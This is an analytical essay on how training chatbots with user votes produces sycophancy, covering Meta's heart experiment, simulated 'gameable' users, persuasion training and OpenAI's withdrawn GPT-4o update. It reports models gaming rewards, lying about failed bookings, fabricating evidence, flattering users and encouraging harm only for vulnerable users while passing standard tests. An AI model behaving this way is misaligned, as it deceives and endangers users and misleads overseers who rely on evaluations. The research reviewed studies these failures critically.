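### Three versions of one chatbot

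Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were slightly more strongly linked to users coming back. They trained a reward model to predict, from up to ten turns of conversation, whether an answer would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted answers in the million training examples to 10%. The chatbot model then wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety. Each of the three had its own set of prompts.

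Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version. Only the weight on hearts changed.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate with real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

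The 28% increase is from a very low baseline. The baseline model got about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, and the aggressive version got about 1,280. The training also changed the model that wrote the other 998,720 answers, on which users gave no feedback.

Han and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 187 to 374 extra hearts per million for the aggressive version, and 7 to 187 for the moderate one. The calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta had randomly assigned users to versions. One affectionate user can leave many hearts, so a million prompts carry less information than a million separate people would. If each user sends $m$ prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two reactions from the same user, the true variance is larger by a factor of

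$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

The moderate version's gain stops being statistically significant once this factor reaches about 1.17, which would take only ten prompts per user and a correlation of 0.02. The aggressive version's gain would stay significant until the factor reached about nine. The aggressive version's 28% gain is therefore probably real, but the moderate version's 9.7% gain could be due to chance.

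Another reason not to treat prompts as independent is that what users ask next depends on what the model has just answered. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on live tests of chatbots, makes this point and therefore counts changing users' requests as one way for a model to raise its score. Meta measured hearts per prompt, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. If a typical chat shrank from ten prompts to eight but still got the same number of hearts, the heart rate would rise by 25% although nobody was happier. There is no evidence that chats shortened by that much, but hearts per user would have been a safer measure.

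Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages depend on an arbitrary zero point. Training a reward model on comparisons determines only the differences between its scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave all its predictions unchanged and turn the 16% loss into 2%. The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points is more meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

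It isn't clear that hearts caused this loss by rewarding unhelpful answers. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, and they attribute the loss to a tradeoff in training, where optimizing more for hearts leaves less room to optimize for anything else. A fourth version, with the same extra weight on a harmless but irrelevant reward, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

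### What the model learned from hearts

Goodbyes are the clearest case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as a chat ends, so the reward model gave farewells high scores, and the chatbot learned to produce them whether or not the chat was ending. The aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, the model answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline ended its reply by asking what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply ended with reassurance and a list of resources.

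Still, only about 3% of the aggressive version's answers contained "bye". More generally, answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed almost the same. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat, where users also have the least to check an answer against.

Given one answer with a heart and one without, the reward model ranked the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in how often real users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users did give hearts to factual answers they believed to be correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone or style. A developer who used such a reward would depend entirely on the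 other reward models for accuracy.

This is good evidence that training on votes produces more of whatever earns them. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because a cheerful model can still point out flaws in a user's story, and Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the heart-trained versions endorsed more of users' mistaken views.

Another team at Meta had similar trouble with thumbs-up feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained separate models to predict whether an answer would get a thumbs-up, but decided that these models were "unsuitable for direct optimization" by reinforcement learning.

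They give four reasons. Users rarely reward a clarifying question but do reward the concrete answer that follows it, so the predictor came to prefer wordy answers to useful questions. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of a chat, when users say thank you. The balance between positive and negative votes varies widely between uses, such as romantic role play and making images, so a predictor can do well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer. The predictor also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns.

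The last two problems concern the premise that votes come from conversations that reveal information about the user. A predictor given the whole conversation learns a lot about who is likely to be pleased, and some of that has nothing to do with the answer. This may also explain part of the heart model's 85%, since users give hearts at very different rates in companionship chats and homework conversations.

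Nie and colleagues used the thumbs predictor only to help rank candidate answers for a training set. Their main reward came from trained annotators, but they over-optimized for that too. A reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but in the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Over-optimizing for an imperfect reward is therefore a general risk, and votes add their own biases.

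Some changes during training have causes other than the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average use of them still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer over 120 training steps because it was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. Meta's heart reward was used with its own set of prompts from real users, so some of the added cheerfulness could have come from those prompts.

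### Rewarding users' agreement with the chatbot

A third company, Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health support chatbot Ash, has tested something closer to endorsement. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real users' behaviour to predict 39 signals, such as whether the user would agree with the chatbot, gain an insight, or come back within days. They then simulated conversations in which the system used different combinations of these signals to choose among four candidate replies at each turn.

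Choosing the reply that the user was most likely to agree with raised the predicted chance of the user returning by 1.47 percentage points, compared with 1.54 for a balanced mix of 26 signals and only 0.78 for choosing directly for return. A company that measured only retention would therefore have little reason to prefer the balanced mix. But when replies were chosen for agreement, simulated users wrote shorter messages and had fewer insights. They also showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

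Their results also complicate the premise about training. Predicted return rose much further when they trained a model on the balanced mix than when they used the mix to choose between replies. Yet users' agreement fell by about four points in several of the trained versions, although the mix rewarded it. Training raises the total reward, so one thing that earns reward can become rarer if others are easier to increase. Predicting what votes will do to a model therefore requires knowing what voters like besides agreement and how easily the model can supply it.

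In a live trial with about 6,700 users in each group, a trained version raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Agreement rose this time, as did signs of insight. Zhu and colleagues didn't give real users the version trained with a reward for agreement alone, because of the risk to vulnerable people. Slingshot benefits when users return, so it deserves credit for publishing the unflattering simulations. Nobody outside the company has repeated them, however.

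### Simulated users who can be gamed

Because of the same ethical problem, the most alarming results come entirely from simulations. Williams and colleagues built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all, to test what a model would learn if some users rewarded harmful answers.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
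| Booking help | A request for a booking, which fails where the user can't see it | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice on actions | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that gives away the user's politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

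In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, which needs only separate good and bad examples, and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

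The chatbot, a version of Llama 3 with safety training, behaved well at first except in some of its advice on actions. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved badly in all four settings. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, which are up to three times as large, also began to behave worse.

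Some of this behaviour spread to conversations where it had not been rewarded. A model trained only on advice about risky actions also lied about bookings. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, so a developer who relied on them could have released the model without noticing the problem. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in private before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

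In these runs, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful or misleading answers could get a positive vote from them. That is hard to believe of people seeking therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which most users gave encouragement of harm low ratings and only a minority rewarded it. Each user had a short profile, and the gameable users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests were no different from the original model's.

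### Why a small minority is enough

This result seems odd at first, because the other 98% of users were voting against harmful answers. It follows from a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the share of users who are gameable. With them, a harmful answer raises the chance of a thumbs-up by $G$, and with everyone else it lowers the chance by $L$. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it has to treat them alike, and harmful answers pay only when

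$$p\,G > (1-p)\,L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose $G$ is 30 percentage points and $L$ is 50. Harmful answers then raise average approval only if more than 62.5% of users are gameable. If only 2% are, switching to harmful answers would lower average approval by 48 points, and training would quickly stop the model from giving them.

If the model can distinguish the two groups, it chooses an answer for each separately. The harmful answer raises approval among gameable users whenever $G$ is positive, but never among everyone else. The share $p$ therefore no longer affects which answer is favored in either group. It still affects the size of the average gain, which is only 0.6 points when $p$ is 2%.

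Real cues fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose a cue, such as a remark about always following the chatbot's advice, appears in a share $t$ of gameable users' conversations and a smaller share $f$ of other users'. A harmful answer to someone who shows the cue pays when

$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{(1-p)\,L}{p\,G}$$

With the same values of $G$ and $L$, the cue has to be only 1.7 times as common among gameable users when they make up half the population, but 82 times as common when they make up 2%. A small minority is therefore safe unless the model has a clear description of who they are.

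In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, gameable and non-gameable users sent identical opening messages, so the model had to infer which kind of user it was talking to from the rest of the conversation. Half of the users were gameable. The trained model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with the others, a ratio of less than four to one. If only 2% of users had been gameable, hints that reliable would have justified a harmful answer only where the gain with a gameable user was over 13 times the loss with a non-gameable one. The researchers expect that the 75% and 20% figures would change with the mix of users.

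The cue can be arbitrary. In another run, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility. When there was no profile and the opening message revealed little about the user, the model struggled to target gameable users in one-turn conversations but had no difficulty in two-turn ones. Ordinary users often have much longer conversations with a chatbot, and some chatbots also remember earlier ones.

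Annotators are better protected because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. The first inequality therefore applies, and training reinforces a trick only if it works on annotators on average. A trick can still meet that condition by exploiting a weakness that most annotators share, such as having no time to check a long answer. The protection also weakens when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because they then reveal things about themselves just as users do. This difference between annotators and users is the strongest reason to think that the second premise, about conversations that show the model who the voter is, affects what training produces.

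### How far to trust the simulation

Williams and colleagues don't claim that real users vote like their simulated ones, but they argue that the 2% result requires only a small fraction of users to reward harmful answers in some settings. It would be surprising if nobody did, and a few may even reward bad behaviour on purpose. Repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human judgements led models to mislead real evaluators about factual questions and code.

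This is a reasonable defence of the claim that such behaviour can emerge, but it doesn't show how often it would. The researchers concede that some details are unrealistic: the booking tool always fails, and users who take the risky action tend to have a good experience and credit the chatbot for it.

How the simulation turned ratings into votes may matter more. Every simulated conversation got a rating, but only those with the highest and lowest ratings were used for training. If the gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 32% of the positive examples while making up only 2% of conversations. With real votes, a minority would have that much influence only if its members also voted unusually often. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, 2% of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set would be 2,000 examples, spread over every topic people discuss with a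 chatbot. That might be enough for a model to learn a pattern as obvious as users saying they depend on the chatbot, but probably not a subtle one.

Meta's experiment, by contrast, involved real users, but it gave their votes little weight relative to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and its published results are averages over all users. Averages can easily miss the behaviour that Williams and colleagues describe. If a model trained on heart reactions had encouraged one user in fifty to do something reckless, the results would look much the same.

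### When a taste for agreement grows in training

Neither experiment says in general when a bias in people's ratings will become stronger in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They begin with the ideal result of training that pursues a reward $r$ while paying a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

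$$\pi_\eta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\eta\,r(x,y)}}{Z_x}$$

As before, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The number $\eta$ measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In this picture, training raises the probability of high-scoring answers that the model might already have given, and it adds no new ones.

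Now let $g$ be 1 if an answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging $g$ over the trained model's answers and subtracting its average over the starting model's gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{\eta\,r}\big)$$

Training therefore increases endorsement of the false belief exactly when endorsement is positively correlated with the exponential weight among the starting model's answers. If training changes the model only slightly, endorsement grows when endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

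Suppose every endorsing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer, and $\eta$ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $e$, about 2.7. A model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time would now do so 40% of the time, while one that started at 1% would rise only to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model that is confident of the truth, whatever the user believes, is effectively immune. That holds for moderate training, but with $\eta$ at 5 the same 1% becomes 60%, so the model's initial confidence delays the change more than it prevents it.

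They then trace the difference in scores back to people's choices. For each pair of an endorsing and a correcting answer, they take the probability $P$ that people prefer the endorsing one and calculate the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, endorsing answers get the higher average score exactly when these log-odds are positive on average.

Even if users usually prefer endorsement to correction, training on their votes won't necessarily make endorsement more common. Suppose one correction is compared with ten endorsing answers. People prefer nine of the ten to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is grotesque flattery, only 1% of the time. In log-odds, each of the nine contributes 0.41 and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly below zero. Gentle training would therefore make endorsement a little rarer. Stronger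 training would make it more common, because it would nearly eliminate the grotesque answer and then favour the nine that people mildly prefer. Voters' dislike of blatant flattery may therefore protect a model from learning to endorse more often early in training, but not later.

The theorem about training holds for any reward, so it applies to votes as well. Take the earlier formula, in which a reward model trained on votes scores an answer's quality $q$ and its endorsement $s$ as $a\,q + b\,s$. Under gentle training, endorsement grows when

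$$a\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,s) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(s) > 0$$

Even if voters like endorsement, so that $b$ is positive, training can still make a model endorse users less if endorsing answers are bad enough in other ways. In the short story example, the congratulatory reply had three more units of endorsement than the critical one and one fewer unit of quality, so it wins if $b$ is more than a third of $a$. The invented value was half of $a$. Where users can see quality directly, as with code that has to run, $a$ is large and the condition is hard to meet.

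Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, sometimes phrased as a tentative guess. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

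They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased endorsement on questions where the reward model tended to score it higher, and reduced it on the others. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the change, which was towards the truth for most of these questions. But these questions have known answers, and the reward models were trained on ordinary preference data. Nobody has published the same measurement for a reward model trained on thumbs votes about stories and quarrels.

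Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts should reward endorsement more than independent annotators would, because they share whatever misconceptions those prompts contain. The comparison of Chatbot Arena's visitors with crowdworkers supports this for moral and interpersonal claims, but not overall.

### Rewarding a change of mind

All these systems reward approval in some form. If votes resemble persuasion data, the effects of rewarding persuasion directly are also relevant. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, with a language model as the person to be persuaded.

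The researchers used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model in training acted as prosecutor and drew on a fixed list of evidence. A larger model acted as a juror and output its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could check whether the prosecutor was making things up.

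With a stubborn juror, who began only 10% sure of guilt, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another, leaving the juror almost certain of guilt. Over the same 100 training steps, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror. They fabricated more against a stubborn juror than against a neutral one. The habit carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

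The reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones, so training reinforced whatever worked. Some honest strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in opinion. User votes have the same gap, because a thumbs-up for a sound argument is recorded the same way as one for an invented fact.

The prosecutor models didn't always invent claims deliberately, in that they couldn't always identify those claims as false. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether their invented claims were true, models with more training were worse at recognising the inventions, and the models did worse still when asked in the middle of a trial. This gives developers less reason to rely on a model trained this way to recognise when it is misleading people.

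The size of the effect may be different in people, because the same kind of language model both played the juror and identified the fabrications. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, invented information didn't make a model more persuasive to humans, and selecting persuasive replies made it only slightly less accurate. Invented evidence may persuade people less than it persuades a simulated juror, or the selection in those experiments, which was much weaker, may not have been strong enough to test this. Unlike the prosecutor model, an ordinary chatbot trained on votes has no verdict to argue for, and the easiest way to get a thumbs-up is often to leave the user's opinion unchanged.

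## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Thumbs votes probably contributed, since OpenAI named them among the causes, but the company has published too little to show how much. The update is the best-known evidence that training on votes can make a chatbot more sycophantic.

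### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising them excessively and calling them geniuses. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Their New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

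According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful statements.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. This softened the behaviour without retraining. On Monday OpenAI began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day, so most users had the update for three or four days. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May.

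### What OpenAI attributed to votes

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and described thumbs votes as something it routinely used to shape its models. In the second post, it said the update had introduced "an additional reward signal" based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Both statements can be true if votes had previously influenced training in another way, such as by helping to select examples, but OpenAI did not explain. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first use of votes as a reward, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

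The use of votes was one of several changes in the update, which also included changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them in a single update. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believed the combination had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy until then. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made the effects worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

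OpenAI made two separate claims about votes. The first is that adding a reward based on votes diluted the main reward, which would be true of any new reward, whatever it favoured. The second is that the votes themselves pushed the model to agree with users. Only the second supports the argument about votes, and OpenAI qualified it with "sometimes" and "likely".

A direct test would be to retrain the model with every combination of the changes switched on or off. Three changes would require eight versions, and comparing them would show how votes affected the model, both alone and combined with the other changes. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company examined the components of the update and reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The article contains no results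 from that investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether the teams retrained the model or only made an informed guess.

Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as a model from November 2024, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a version from late March 2025, which employees called GG. Their account fits better with OpenAI's statement that it went back to the previous version. GG was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" over more than one recent update, and in March he had already received a wave of emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

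If votes first became a reward in the April update, that reward cannot explain how GG behaved. It can explain at most the difference between GG and its replacement. The effect could still be large, because the theory of Shapira and colleagues implies that the same reward changes a model more if the model already endorses false beliefs fairly often.

### How a second reward can change the winner

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose the main reward, for accuracy and helpfulness, gives the critical reply to the short story 8 points out of 10 and the congratulatory reply 6. The votes reward gives them 4 and 9. A third reward, for using what the chatbot remembers about the writer, gives them 5 and 8. The total reward for a reply $y$ is a weighted average,

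$$R(y) = w_{\text{main}}\,r_{\text{main}}(y) + w_{\text{votes}}\,r_{\text{votes}}(y) + w_{\text{memory}}\,r_{\text{memory}}(y)$$

where the three weights add up to one.

| Weights (main, votes, memory) | Critical reply | Congratulatory reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | **8.00** | 6.00 |
| 80%, 20%, 0% | **7.20** | 6.60 |
| 85%, 0%, 15% | **7.55** | 6.30 |
| 65%, 20%, 15% | 6.75 | **6.90** |

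The critical reply wins when the developer adds either new reward alone, but loses when the developer adds both. Someone who tested the two additions separately would have approved each one. Votes alone could also reverse the result, but only if they had more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the weight.

Votes have more influence than their weight alone suggests. In the second row, votes have a quarter of the main reward's weight, but the two replies differ by five points on votes and only two on the main reward. After weighting, the congratulatory reply leads by 1.0 point on votes and the critical reply leads by 1.6 on the main reward, so votes cancel more than half of the critical reply's lead.

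OpenAI has not published the actual weights it gave each reward in training, whereas Meta published the weights for its experiment with hearts. OpenAI has not said whether memory and fresher data were used as rewards. Memory could also have contributed to the model's sycophancy by giving it more information about what each user wanted to hear.

### Why the release tests missed it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI tested abilities such as mathematics and coding automatically, had in-house experts chat with the model, and ran safety checks. The safety checks that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, comparing thumbs votes, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guide to model behavior discourages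 it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Engineers reportedly built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH as the April update.

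User approval therefore influenced the update at least twice, first as a reward in training and then as grounds for release. The formula for the chance of a thumbs-up shows why the second use was a poor check on the first. In that formula, approval depends on $a\,q + b\,s + c$, where $q$ is quality, $s$ is endorsement of the user's view and $c$ is everything else. Random assignment makes $c$ about equal for the two groups of users, so the new version does better in the A/B test when

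$$a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s > 0$$

where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta s$ are the average changes in quality and endorsement from the old version to the new one. With the earlier invented weights of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a version whose answers are half a unit worse but two units more endorsing comes out ahead by half a unit. A reward model trained on votes would favour it for the same reason. The A/B test could have revealed that training had failed to please users, but it couldn't reveal that training had pleased them in the wrong way.

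OpenAI's other two user measures can also go up when a chatbot becomes more agreeable. Chatbot Arena data show that people choosing between two answers lean slightly towards the more agreeable one, and in Slingshot's simulations, choosing replies for agreement raised the predicted rate at which users return. A good result on all three measures is therefore weaker evidence of quality than good results on three unrelated tests would be.

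OpenAI says that some expert testers who chatted with the model felt its behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found the model off, and three employees said that the team had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

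The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI overlooked the problem or overruled people who had identified it. The employees spoke months later, and some of the article's sources were anonymous, but several of them described the same warning, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in appearing not to have been warned. The employees' version seems more likely, though the concern may never have reached the formal review in those words. The decision itself is undisputed, since OpenAI acknowledges that it weighed the testers' doubts against good test results, launched because of "the positive signals from the users", and was wrong to do so.

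OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It did not promise in either post to stop training on votes. In the first, it said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction gets more weight.

### Why users complained about a model that testers had liked

Many users objected to HH within days, which is odd if users reward agreement. The A/B test and the complaints are conflicting evidence of what users want.

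The complaints and the favorable A/B test results may have come from different people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users". ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 100,000 angry users would have been only 0.02% of them, and a trial with 10,000 participants would have included about two. An A/B test can therefore correctly show that the average user is pleased without predicting a public outcry.

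Each vote also rated a single answer, while the complaints were about a pattern across many answers. A writer may enjoy the first compliment on a short story, but the compliment stops meaning anything once every draft gets it. OpenAI hinted at this when it said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The A/B test is evidence against this explanation, because users came back to HH more often. If they were tiring of the praise, it hadn't yet affected their habits. OpenAI has not said how long the test lasted.

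Evidence from later complaints suggests that people often need more than one answer to recognise sycophancy, and few would test for it before giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, between July and December 2025. Users detected sycophancy by proposing deliberately bad ideas, putting the same question to a rival chatbot, or rewording a question to see whether the answer changed with it. One user gave ChatGPT flawed business plans and found that it supported them all.

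Some users who noticed the flattery had learned to skip the compliments and read only the substance, which left them little reason to give a thumbs-down. ChatGPT had convinced another user that a project would succeed, but the user lost all motivation on learning that the chatbot tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Any thumbs-up the user gave before learning this would have stayed in the data.

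Publicity may have changed how people judged the answers. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot, some of them under a banner warning that it was sycophantic. The more explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their opinion of its quality and their willingness to use it again. In late April, widely shared examples such as the cereal cafe may have acted as a similar warning, which people in the A/B test had not received.

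However, the banners did not make the chatbot less influential. A wave of complaints therefore shows that users had a lower opinion of the flattery, but not that they had become resistant to it.

The complaints may also have covered only part of the problem. Readers in the studies by Rehani and colleagues distrusted fawning but hardly minded uncritical agreement. Extravagant praise was HH's most conspicuous trait, and removing HH dealt with it. Users then got back GG, which Altman himself counted among the sycophantic models. Public anger may stop the crudest flattery but leave quieter agreement in place.

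These explanations are compatible, and OpenAI has figures that would help distinguish them. OpenAI says it monitored user feedback during the weekend after the release, but it hasn't published the daily share of votes that were thumbs-up. If that share fell between Friday and Sunday, votes helped alert OpenAI to the problem and the A/B test was too short or too small, but if it held steady, the complaints revealed something that the votes hadn't.

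### The opposite complaint

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

Altman responded that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing old models had been a mistake. Tech Justice Law (2025), a legal organisation, quotes his post in a lawsuit against OpenAI. By mid-October, OpenAI was preparing to make ChatGPT friendlier again, and customers could choose its personality. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked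 to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The protesters may have valued the old models for reasons other than sycophancy. Altman's post referred to people who relied on them for their work, and a model can be warm without endorsing mistakes. But some people did defend the validation itself. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the Reddit discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.46% negative ones. They counted emotional words near terms such as "flattery", so these figures don't measure how many people held each view.

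Their reading of individual posts is more informative. The defenders were often people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some said ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Other users worried that such people were the most likely to become dependent on it. The same answer may therefore get a thumbs-up both from a lonely person it helps and from one it harms.

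Complaints are as self-selected as votes, and OpenAI received opposing complaints within six months. A developer who simply followed the loudest users would have made ChatGPT less agreeable in April and more agreeable in the autumn.

### The update in court

Lawyers have since used OpenAI's explanation against it. The most direct example is an amended complaint that Tech Justice Law filed in December 2025 for Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. The complaint quotes OpenAI's statements about the thumbs reward and the weakened primary signal as evidence that the company deliberately put user satisfaction ahead of safety and accuracy. It leaves out OpenAI's qualifications, including the words "we believe" and the mention of other changes in the update. It also attributes research findings to OpenAI that evidently came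 from Cheng and colleagues.

Timing is a bigger problem, because Brooks's delusion lasted about three weeks and OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days. Most of his conversations must therefore have been with another version, and his case is better evidence of how sycophantic ChatGPT was more generally. An independent investigator ran OpenAI's own classifiers on one of the conversations, which included more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The classifiers flagged 83% of those messages for excessive validation and more than 85% for unwavering agreement. After the April update, OpenAI conceded that it had not yet made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of its release process.

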